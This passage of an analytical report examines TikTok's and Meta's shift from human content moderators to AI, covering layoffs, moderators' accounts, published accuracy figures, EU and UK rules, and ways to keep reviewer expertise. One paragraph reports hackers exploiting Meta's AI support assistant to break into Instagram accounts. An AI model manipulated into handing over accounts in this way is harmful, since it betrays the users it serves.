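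The timing gives the workers a serious argument, but TikTok was also cutting trust and safety jobs in other countries, so the vote is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The reason for the redundancies matters for expertise as well as employment law, because if TikTok made people redundant for supporting a union, it wasn't choosing whom to keep by how well they judged videos.

Some of the London work went to other people rather than to software. Sky News reported that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the moderators. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, named Kenya and the Philippines as likely destinations. In its *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, British unions and safety campaigners asked Parliament to investigate. Even an excellent agency reviewer in Manila would have to learn British slang and politics from a distance,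 much as reviewers in Nairobi had to learn Tanzanian usage.

### What moderators say about the tools

In 2025, Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators working across several platforms, and 12 said their AI tools made the job harder. The Star republished Bloomberg's article as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*.

One of them, whom Bloomberg calls Kevin, works for a TikTok contractor and reviews videos from sub-Saharan Africa. He estimated that the AI was wrong up to 70% of the time. In one video, it pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said that about 80% of the suggestions were wrong, so her team no longer looked at them.

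These are impressions from people whose jobs are at risk, and they may also reflect which videos the software sends to moderators. Suppose software decides 9,500 of 10,000 videos by itself and gets 1% of them (95) wrong. It sends the other 500 to moderators with a suggested answer, and 70% of those suggestions (350) are wrong. The moderators would be right to call the suggestions useless, even though the software had the right answer for more than 95% of all the videos.

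The moderators' examples are more informative than their percentages. One said the AI reliably detected skimpy underwear but didn't make an exception for people standing near water. A TikTok moderator of Dutch-language videos said the AI missed regional context, such as different dialects of Flemish. Michael Nkoko, who used to work for a Meta contractor, said wrongful removals led to appeals that he had to handle on top of his daily quota.

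Several moderators thought they were training their replacements. One of them, Kevin, corrected the AI's mistakes and added very specific labels. For a video of a fight, he had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hand came down at a certain speed and whether the other person reacted. His colleagues often received the same video, which he took as a sign that the company was training a model on their answers. His managers hadn't told him this, and a company might also send the same video to several reviewers to check whether they agree.

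Peter, another Nigerian moderator, used to report slurs that the AI had missed. The system later began to recognise some of them by itself, including a derogatory Hausa word for marginalised groups. Software can therefore learn at least individual words from moderators, but once Peter leaves, someone else will have to notice new slurs.

TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage and that new tools had to meet firm quality benchmarks. It also said that its moderators were removing 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because software was handling more of them. Kevin's account supports this argument for automation. He planned to leave after four years because of depression, so TikTok would have lost his knowledge of the region even if it had not bought a language model.

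### Parliament asks for the evidence

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted to know how TikTok could cut staff without making users less safe. DIGIT reported that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, thought the cuts contradicted the company's earlier evidence, which described tens of thousands of safety professionals working around the clock.

Ali Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, replied in November 2025 that the evidence pointed to faster and more effective moderation "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". TikTok thus acknowledged that it was relying on outside workers as well as AI. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), the MPs complained that he hadn't shared the data or the risk assessment behind this conclusion.

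Law told a committee hearing in March 2026 that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Law said the company had first tested whether the changes would lead to better results, and had given some of the data to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Ofcom may therefore be able to check TikTok's claim in a way the public can't.

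He also described two of the jobs that TikTok had cut worldwide. Some people had labelled content for AI, work that he said technical progress had made obsolete. Others had trained teams to interpret the company's rules. He said the remaining specialists could now concentrate on nuance, trends and their own areas of expertise.

TikTok still uses human labelling, however. Kevin was doing it for a contractor in 2025, and the TikTok system that Yu and colleagues described in 2026 relies on annotators. The company may need fewer labels than before, or it may be getting them from cheaper workers.

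Cutting the trainers could matter more. Trainers learn which parts of a rule reviewers keep misunderstanding, and the policy team can use this to improve the rule. The outside reviewers TikTok now uses still need training sessions, even though a language model doesn't. Law said the company had built up additional resources but didn't say who now trains these reviewers.

On the day of the hearing, police published a report about TikTok's live broadcasts, where viewers can send virtual gifts to the person broadcasting. The police had found that sex offenders were widely using these gifts to reward children for performing specific acts. One MP asked how the new system had missed something he thought a person would have spotted instantly. Law replied that only automation could cope with 100 million uploads a day. He had said earlier that the police had information from outside TikTok that would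 help the company improve its tools.

The case doesn't show that the job cuts caused the failure, since the behaviour in the police report may have begun long before them. TikTok also bans under-18s from sending or receiving live gifts, so its age checks must have failed too. But each gift and each movement can look harmless on its own, and someone has to see how they fit together. TikTok's remaining specialists are supposed to find trends like this, but the police reported this one.

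### TikTok's figures and the cuts of 2026

The committee had also asked whether TikTok had more misinformation than a year earlier. TikTok (2026) answered in a letter with figures for the last quarter of each year.

| | October–December 2024 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Rule-breaking share of published videos | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
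| Misinformation removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Misinformation removed before anyone viewed it | 80.1% | 93% |

The number of misinformation videos removed before anyone saw them rose from about 1.04 million to 2.61 million. This suggests a large improvement in detection, though part of the increase may have come from more misinformation. The number removed after someone had seen them fell from roughly 258,000 to 196,000, perhaps because fewer videos got past the first check. But that number would also fall if the platform had fewer people looking for these videos, and the percentage of removals that were quick would then rise while more misinformation stayed up.

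The fall from 0.7% to 0.5% is hard to interpret too. At 100 million uploads a day, TikTok would receive about 9.2 billion videos in a quarter, and 175 million removals would be 1.9% of them. The 0.5% might leave out videos that TikTok blocked before publication, but the letter doesn't explain the calculation.

The London cuts finished only at the end of 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what happened after people left. TikTok said it had spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, but it didn't say how much went to staff, contractors and technology.

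TikTok made more cuts in July 2026. AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026) quotes an employee's estimate that about 20 trust and safety jobs were cut in Singapore. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) cites media reports that staff in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe also lost their jobs. TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reports that the move to AI affected hundreds of moderators.

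In August, TikTok announced that it would close its office in Nashville, Tennessee, and lay off 250 employees, including moderation staff, from 5 October (Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026)). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that the company would create 320 new jobs there but that about 300 workers would go overall. If 300 is the net loss, around 620 existing jobs would disappear. Some of the departing workers might be able to move into the new jobs, and how many do will partly determine how much knowledge TikTok keeps in Dublin.

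*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. When the London workers took legal action, the company had said that it removed 91% automatically, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*. If the two shares measure the same thing, removals that depended on people fell from about 16 million a quarter to under 6 million.

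That fall could mean that software now removes the videos people used to remove, that nobody removes some of them, or both. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the software misses. To find out how much the software misses now, TikTok would need experienced people to check a random sample of the videos it leaves up.

### Meta automates its product reviews

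Meta's programme began outside content moderation, with the checks on new Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp features before launch. For years, people had done almost all of this work, assessing whether a feature could invade users' privacy, harm minors or spread toxic content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported from internal documents that software would soon handle up to 90% of it.

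Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. Previously, it couldn't launch without the risk reviewers' approval. Now the team itself generally decides whether to ask for a human review, which it can do if a project involves new risks or if it wants more advice.

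Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for new and complex issues. But the documents seen by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

The weak point is deciding when to involve a person. A team has to recognise an unfamiliar risk before it can ask for help, and engineers have less experience of abuse than reviewers do. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

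Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, thought that automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked it. That seems reasonable for a new button colour, but less so for a feature like TikTok's live gifts, because a questionnaire can cover known dangers to children but may miss tricks that offenders haven't invented yet.

Meta planned to keep decisions about products and data for the European Union with its Irish headquarters, so European users may have more protection. Comparing the problems that emerged after launches under each system would be valuable, but an outsider would need Meta's records to do it.

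### Half of Meta's human reviews

By spring 2025, Meta was using language models to review posts. It reported that the models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, and it used them to clear posts when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. That April, its contractor Telus cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona.

By December, Meta was planning to move to more advanced models over the next few years. It expected to need less human review where software could easily do the work, and to concentrate its experts on the most sensitive and difficult areas. In March 2026, Meta said it would also rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its internal systems and workforce. It promised that "Experts will design, train, oversee, and evaluate our AI systems," but did not say how many experts it would need or how many contractors it would drop.

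According to a Financial Times report summarised by heise online, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests by June. Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

The 90% target applies to review tasks for some content types, but it is easy to misquote as a share of staff, as in the title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which cites Axios for the 50% figure. Suppose half of Meta's review tasks involve content types with a 90% target and AI does half of the rest. People would then do 30% of all the tasks, not 10%. The number of reviewers could fall by more or less than the number of tasks, depending on how much longer the remaining posts take to review.

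Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta wanted to replace reviewers mainly to help pay for its huge investments in AI, and that doing so would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the change improved quality. Both motives could be real, but if the savings matter most, Meta has less reason to spend them on giving the remaining reviewers more time for hard cases.

Meta also changed its moderation model. It had reportedly used Google's Gemini, but then told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark. Running its own model gives Meta more control over updates. But two models can make different mistakes on the same posts, so good test results for Gemini wouldn't show that Muse Spark was ready. Meta has claimed that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but the model isn't named in the reported claim.

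Contracted reviewers lost work first, because Meta didn't renew some contracts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, August 2026) reported that cuts by Meta and TikTok in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the companies were moving part of the work elsewhere as well as turning to AI.

### The second wave of layoffs

Under a plan called Project OT, Meta also considered shrinking many teams of its own employees by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents, supervised by smaller groups of highly skilled staff. Reuters reported the plan in August 2026, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace* summarises the Reuters investigation.

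The plan had two stages, in May and November. On 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg cancelled the planning for November. Reuters couldn't establish why he did so. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and it moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. Meta confirmed the two stages but said that the 60% applied only to scenarios for certain teams and that several major units were never part of the exercise.

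The agents were producing much more code. Changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that AI agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than he had expected.

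Writing software is a very different job from judging posts, so none of this measures how well Meta's moderation works. A model that reads a comment and returns a decision can fail in far fewer ways than an agent that changes a company's infrastructure. The episode shows that Meta's leaders were willing to plan large cuts based on abilities they expected AI to develop. In moderation, though, Meta has promised to wait until a system consistently does better than its current methods.

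In June, hackers exploited Meta's new AI support assistant to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. Meta had introduced the assistant worldwide in March to help with tasks such as resetting passwords and reporting scams. Support staff have long dealt with thieves who pretend to have lost a password, and people with that experience would have been useful testers. It isn't publicly known whether Meta asked any of them to test the assistant.

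### "Skeleton teams" and better precision

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the move to AI moderation had been "a mess". They complained that the systems had trouble with languages other than English and often removed posts that should have stayed up. According to Dupré, some employees tried to contact another team about a problem and found that the team no longer existed. One said that users with complicated cases struggled to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew somebody at Meta.

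The employees described the remaining groups as "skeleton teams", but summaries of the Guardian's report disagree about their size. Dupré writes that some had only two-thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, says that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds. If the two-thirds figure applied to a team of 30, 20 people would remain by Dupré's account and 10 by bdnews24's.

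Meta's published figures are more favourable. In the table, the late 2025 precision figures are from the third quarter and the prevalence figures are from the fourth.

| | Late 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | more than 90% | around 91% |
| Precision, Instagram | more than 87% | around 92% |
| Prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
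| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

On Instagram, wrong removals fell from as many as 13 in every 100 to about 8 while language models were taking over much of the reviewing. Facebook's precision, the share of removals that were correct, barely changed. If AI had made moderation much worse everywhere by June, precision should have fallen on both platforms, unless the people who labelled the samples had also become less reliable.

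The employees could still be right about what they saw. The published figures end in June, and the Guardian's report appeared five months later, after Meta had planned to automate more. A worldwide average can also hide mistakes in smaller languages. The number of mistakes can grow even as precision improves. With an error rate of 8% instead of 13%, Instagram would make more wrong removals if it removed over 63% more posts.

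Precision doesn't cover the complaint about disbanded teams. When a user reaches someone who can correct a mistaken removal, it counts as one error whether the correction took an hour or three months. In the Colombian cartoon case, reviewers restored 210 posts while the entry that caused the removals stayed in place. A company with fewer people to contact could have more problems like this with no change in its precision.

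Violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram, which Meta attributed to world events. This is plausible because people share more violent footage during wars, and prevalence in most other areas stayed about the same. A shortage of experienced reviewers could also have contributed, since someone has to distinguish a news report of an attack from a video that celebrates it. Comparing countries with similar news but different levels of automation would help Meta separate the two causes.

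Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, has collected evidence that supports the employees' side. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly average rose roughly sixfold, from about 18 to 110.

These numbers are too small, and probably too selective, to estimate Meta's error rate. A campaign group's count can grow because more people have heard of the group, or because an election or protest makes a takedown seem worth recording. The reported totals also don't separate AI decisions from human ones or show how many accounts had broken a rule. They cover accounts, while Meta's precision figure covers removed content, so the two could move in opposite directions and both be correct.

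A cluster of takedowns can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in a worldwide average. If 50 of the removed accounts belonged to health educators who had used the same medical term, a specialist could find the mistake in an afternoon. Meta would need to have the right team, and someone there would need to receive the list of accounts.

### What each company kept

TikTok let employees go and gave some of their work to outside agencies. Meta, by contrast, is using fewer outside contractors and says it will strengthen its own workforce, though it cut a tenth of that workforce in May.

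| Work | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Kept in a department led from San Jose | Kept, with an internal forum that consults outside experts |
| Reviewing posts | Cut many in-house jobs and moved some abroad to agencies | Cutting contractors but keeping people for the highest-risk decisions |
| Labelling for AI | Cut some in-house labellers; contractors still labelled in 2025 | Used past appeal decisions; company-wide, moved some staff into producing training data |
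| Teaching the rules | Cut some trainers | Not stated |
| New threats and crises | Created a dedicated crisis team and kept specialists to study trends | Kept investigators; employees report that some teams have disbanded |
| Fact-checking | Buys it in from about 20 organisations | Buys it in outside the United States, where it is testing notes written by users |

TikTok's crisis team has added to the company's expertise. During unrest in Britain, TikTok had assembled 100 people from different departments. It now has staff whose only job is to notice crises early and bring the right people together, so they can learn from one crisis to the next. These staff still depend on colleagues who know the country where the crisis is happening.

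TikTok and Meta have protected the jobs of people who write moderation rules better than the jobs of people who told them where the rules failed. TikTok's trainers and labellers gave some of this feedback, as did Meta's contracted reviewers, though Meta's reviewers were not always listened to. Both companies also consult outside experts, such as TikTok's regional safety councils, who can explain a culture or a type of harm but don't read thousands of posts a week.

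Neither company has said publicly how many experienced reviewers remain for each language and type of abuse after the latest cuts, or who took over the work of the teams that closed. TikTok has said which kinds of jobs it removed, but not how many of the London staff did each one. Meta has described what its experts will do, but it hasn't said whether they include any of the contractors who had been making the decisions.

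## Ways of keeping expertise, and what they cost

A company that automates most of its reviewing can keep people who know its content well if it gives them regular work and trains their successors. Hardly anyone has tested how to do this with content reviewers, so much of the case for these methods comes from failures at companies that didn't use them.

### Specialists who do more than supervise

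The most direct method is to employ a permanent group of specialists. Pinterest uses such a group to label its golden set, and Meta suggests it will do something similar by strengthening its internal workforce. This mainly protects against losing expertise when people leave. A platform that ends a contract with an outside company loses everyone on that contract at once, whereas employees usually leave one at a time and can teach their replacements first.

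The group needs at least two people for each language, or a single resignation could leave nobody who reads Tamil. For 50 languages, that means 100 specialists. If a fifth of them leave each year, the company needs 20 new ones a year, and if training takes six months, it will have about 10 trainees at any time. At $90,000 each, the average FanBase paid its reviewers, these 110 people would cost $9.9 million a year in wages. That is about 0.5% of what TikTok said it spent on trust and safety in 2025. The full cost would be higher, because the company would also need managers and separate experts on subjects such as child safety. A large platform could probably afford it, but a small one might have to cover fewer languages.

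Pinterest's experience is evidence that specialists can provide good reference labels, but not that they keep their skill over time. Specialists who only monitor a model would be in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators.

Rotating specialists between jobs can give them more practice. A specialist might spend two months reviewing ordinary posts, two writing guidance and two trying to fool the classifier. Each job helps with the others, since someone who has struggled to apply a rule has a good idea of how to reword it. Rotation also helps with recruitment because reviewers can try policy work before applying for a permanent policy job.

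The best evidence for rotation is indirect. It comes from places where reviewing and rule-writing overlap, such as FanBase and Reddit, and none of these studies compared teams that rotated with teams that didn't.

People who change jobs work more slowly at first, and an investigator who moves on after two months may never get to know a scam network well. The platform would probably also have to employ its contracted reviewers directly before it could rotate them between jobs.

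### Blind samples and the staff they need

Regular blind sampling is a cheaper source of practice. The company picks posts at random and hides the model's decision while two people judge each post separately. They then see the model's decision and discuss any disagreement. The resulting error rates are also more trustworthy, because neither reviewer can defer to the model. Nobody has measured whether blind sampling slows skill fade among moderators.

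The number of posts to relabel depends on the margin of error the company will accept:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The table assumes that about 10% of the model's removals are wrong, that the company takes a separate sample for each of 50 languages, and that two reviewers each spend three minutes on every post.

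| Margin of error | Posts per language | Hours per language | Hours for 50 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | 14 | 695 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 87 | 4,325 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 346 | 17,290 |

A group of 100 specialists, two per language, could measure the error rate to within two percentage points every month if each spent 43 hours on it. If they can review for 120 hours a month, that would take about a third of their time and leave the rest for escalated cases, policy and testing. Measuring it to within one point would take each specialist 173 hours, so they could do it only once a quarter.

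The company could save a lot of work by taking one worldwide sample of 3,458 removals, but it would learn very little about smaller languages. A language with 0.5% of all removals would contribute about 17 posts, giving a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. If the error rate in that language rose from 10% to 30%, the worldwide rate would rise only from 10% to 10.1%.

Rare harms also need their own samples. If 100 out of every million published posts use a coded phrase to encourage suicide, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

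To find more, the company can sample heavily from the posts that its software scores as most suspicious. If 80 of the 100 harmful posts are among the 10,000 with the highest scores, reading 1,000 of those at random should turn up about 8. Each represents ten posts, so the company would estimate that the group contains 80 harmful posts. But the remaining 20 are among the other 990,000 posts, and reading 1,000 of those gives only a 2% chance of finding one. For abuse that the software doesn't detect, the company still depends on investigators, user reports and people outside the company.

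The choice of sample also affects what reviewers learn. Published posts are nearly all harmless, so they show reviewers how people normally use a monkey emoji but give little practice in recognising abuse. Removed posts give more of that practice but show less normal use. A mixture would be better practice than either alone, as long as the company calculates separate error rates for published and removed posts.

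### Reasons on file and cases for training

When an experienced reviewer leaves, the company keeps her past decisions but usually not her reasons. It can ask specialists to write a short note on each hard case, covering what the post meant, which detail decided the case and what would have changed the answer. For the Kenyan dance video, the note might explain that the red ochre and the setting identified the event as a cultural festival, and that red paint in a sexual video would not justify the same decision. The note should also record any disagreement, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a close decision for an obvious one.

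Writing notes on 200 hard cases a week would take only about 17 hours, at five minutes each. But notes preserve only part of what the reviewer knew because, as Polanyi described, people know more than they can put into words. Notes can also get lost, as Facebook's 2017 guidance did, so someone has to keep them searchable and mark the ones a new policy has overturned.

The same cases can help train newcomers. A trainee judges an old post without seeing the outcome, then compares her answer and reasons with the specialist's. In a week she could work through 200 difficult posts that might take a year to arrive in an ordinary queue. This replaces some of the practice that junior reviewers used to get on the job. Existing staff could also use the archive to practise for emergencies.

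Bainbridge doubted the value of classroom teaching without practice, which is a reason to train moderators on real posts and ask them for real decisions. But an archive of Sheng insults from 2024 would prepare them poorly for moderating in 2027, and some archived decisions are wrong, as in the two monkey emoji cases. Specialists therefore have to check the archive, add recent cases and relabel old ones after each policy change. The company must also limit how long it keeps users' posts, and it can't treat child abuse images as ordinary training material.

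### Help from outside the company

Outside specialists and local organisations can supply knowledge that a platform never had or has lost. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism, sent the Oversight Board a comment on using language models in moderation. The comment covers uneven enforcement against accounts with large audiences that repeatedly spread hate, and the need to interpret context. An organisation like this keeps its knowledge when a platform's staff leave, and it may hear about a new code word before the platform does.

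These groups don't give the platform's staff practice, and they have their own priorities. A group that monitors one kind of hatred may notice every example of it but have less reason to look for wrongful removals, so the platform should consult groups with different views and pay them for substantial work. It also needs an employee who can act on their reports, or their warnings may go unanswered, as SMEX says some of its own did.

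Professional bodies help people stay in the field after losing a job. The Trust and Safety Professional Association, a membership organisation founded in 2020, runs a conference, publishes teaching material and lists jobs. A laid-off specialist can use it to find work at another platform, and a newcomer can learn the basics without first working as a reviewer. But members can't freely share their employers' confidential guidance or users' private posts, so much of the most useful knowledge stays inside each company.

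ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched in 2025 to provide free moderation software. Open tools let a small platform spend its money on people instead of building its own review system. They also make skills easier to transfer, because a reviewer who changes employers may already know the software. The platform still has to pay someone to run the tools and decide its rules. No published test has examined whether ROOST reduces the loss of expertise.

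### Legal duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's online safety codes both create some demand for expertise, though neither explicitly requires a platform to preserve it.

Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and bars them from relying solely on automation. An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording leaves room for staff to supervise at a higher level rather than review each appeal. A platform might then use a model to decide most appeals while qualified employees check samples and handle exceptions. How much expertise the rule protects depends on what courts and regulators accept as supervision.

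Platforms must also give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. They should make all reasonable efforts to provide enough staff for it, according to *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a guide to this part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

Article 42 requires the largest platforms to publish how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support, according to the text on Hannes Snellman's site. The European Commission says these reports must appear at least every six months. A platform with only one Italian-speaking moderator can meet the requirement by reporting that number. The required information doesn't include how long moderators have worked there or how many experienced ones have left, although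 X has published some figures on time in the role.

Even so, Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, used the reports to show large differences between languages in the number of moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the staffing figures with estimates of how much people post in each language, and found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

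Comparing platforms remains difficult. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistent data as a significant obstacle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for the reports, but the odd recall figures for late 2025 suggest that companies can fill in the same form in different ways. EU reporting is also broken down by the Union's official languages, so it leaves out Kiswahili and Sheng. Meta publishes similar staffing information for Türkiye, so at least one company can produce it for a country outside the Union.

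*Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that EU rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight but rarely state a need for people to supply context. The latest action against Meta fits that description. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* legally binding changes to how users report posts and appeal decisions, which Meta must make within four months. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that people who appeal will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files. A user could then explain that a word they used meant "friend", but Meta would still need someone, or a good enough model, to judge whether that was true.

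British rules deal more directly with staffing. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June, recommends that large services and those with several kinds of risk give moderation enough resources to meet their own policies and targets, allowing for sudden surges in demand and the languages their British users need. These services should also train moderators, update that training as new harms appear, and fill any gaps they find in moderators' understanding. They should set targets for both accuracy and speed.

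These staffing and training measures were already in Ofcom's first codes, which took effect in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert lists later amendments as in force from 30 September 2026. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the related legal duties, but the codes aren't binding in themselves, and a company can use other measures if it records how they meet those duties.

A company could follow this advice and still lose most of its experienced reviewers. If a model meets the accuracy target, moderation may need fewer people, and the training measure then covers only those who remain. For child abuse images, Ofcom wants people to check an appropriate share of what the matching software finds, with less review as the software becomes more accurate. That spares people from looking at these images, but it also reduces practice. The most useful measure for keeping expertise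 may be the one that says services should track new kinds of illegal content, using evidence from moderation, complaints, the police and outside experts, and report them regularly to their most senior governing body. It barely mentions expertise, but the work is hard to do well without people who can recognise something new.

British policy is also moving towards more automation. In its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November, Ofcom decided to recommend software that detects previously unknown child abuse images, and wider use of matching for known ones. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on automated detection of more kinds of harm. Its list of main decisions includes no new measure on moderators' expertise. The new recommendations still have to go through Parliament.

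### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation recommends

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, would give people a larger role than either set of rules does. Its recommendations are the second part of a series that began in July with *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). As that title suggests, the EFF doesn't expect platforms to stop automating.

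It makes eight recommendations. Automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Companies should disclose when and how they use it, and regularly audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data, in conflict zones and among vulnerable groups. Users should be able to appeal, explain the context and get a prompt decision from a human moderator. Companies should assess and publish how their moderation affects human rights, and hold contractors to the same principles. The last two recommendations are for lawmakers, who should not require automated moderation, even indirectly, or dictate platforms' technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular speech.

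None of the eight is specifically about retaining experienced staff, but human appeals would give reviewers a steady supply of disputed cases, and good audits would need people who know the smaller languages. To support its concern about language, the group cites leaked Meta documents, according to which software for detecting terrorist content was wrong in 77% of its deletions of nonviolent Arabic posts. The wording is puzzling, since deleting a nonviolent post would normally be a mistake every time. The figure may be the share of all the software's Arabic deletions that were wrong.

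Having people review appeals is affordable, at least at the volumes seen in 2020. YouTube received 325,000 appeals in its busiest quarter that year. At three minutes each, they would take 16,250 hours to review, or about 45 people each working 120 hours a month for the quarter. More careful review or more appeals would raise the cost, but it would still be far lower than the cost of having a person review every uncertain post.

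The first recommendation is harder to defend as a general rule. If a model recognises spam better than people do, requiring a person to approve each decision adds delay and teaches the reviewer very little. Keeping human judgment for appeals, hard cases and random checks would preserve much of the benefit with less delay. The advice also conflicts with British policy, because Ofcom's plans for proactive detection come close to what the group asks lawmakers to avoid.

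### The harm in the work

Reviewers gain much of their skill by looking at material that nobody should have to see for a living, often for low pay. If software can do the job, it could be cruel for a company to keep people in it to retain their expertise. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that people disapprove when moderation traumatises workers, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI takes over.

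There is serious evidence that moderation work harms the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports with a Nairobi court in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. People who join a lawsuit may be among the worst affected, so these cases can't establish how common the condition is among all reviewers, but that many diagnoses would be hard to dismiss. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* on moderators in Nairobi who said the job had harmed their mental health.

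Low pay and lack of respect are part of the problem. Dupré notes that Sama, Meta's longtime moderation partner in Africa, has been called a sweatshop over its treatment of poorly paid staff. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators who spent years looking at the worst of social media without anyone telling them what the work was for. Moving moderators into AI training doesn't necessarily improve their conditions. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports low wages, dead-end jobs and a lack of mental health protections among American data workers.

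Automation greatly reduces the total harm to reviewers, but it may help those who remain much less. Suppose 10,000 reviewers each see 1,500 posts a shift, of which 5%, or 75, are disturbing. Software then takes over the easy posts, and 1,000 reviewers each get 100 difficult ones, half of them disturbing. Disturbing views fall from 750,000 to 50,000 per shift, but each remaining reviewer still sees 50 disturbing posts and may have to study each one for minutes instead of seconds.

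Better tools can reduce that exposure. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning realistic images into cartoons or artistic versions that are less upsetting but still recognisable. A tool could also blur an image until the reviewer chooses to look, play video without sound, or show a written description first. But such changes can remove information the reviewer needs. For example, showing the Kenyan dance in black and white would hide the red ochre. Some of the practitioners Zhang and colleagues surveyed or interviewed also struggled to fit automated tools into their work, even tools meant to protect them.

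Gradual training needn't expose moderators to worse material than their job requires. Someone who will judge political satire in Tamil doesn't need to practise on videos of killings. Much of the knowledge that is hardest to automate concerns slang, jokes, reclaimed slurs and local politics, which can be upsetting but are rarely as harmful to look at as gore. Gore is also quick to recognise, so it makes sense to automate that first and keep people for posts whose meaning is unclear.

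In child exploitation and self-harm cases, some of the most disturbing posts also need skilled judgment. Reviewers should handle them only by choice, with good pay and medical care, and should be able to move to other work without losing their jobs. Rotation makes this easier, since someone who leaves the queue can still use what she learned there to write guidance or test a model. It also costs more, because if nobody spends more than two hours a day on the worst material, the company needs four trained people to cover an eight-hour shift.
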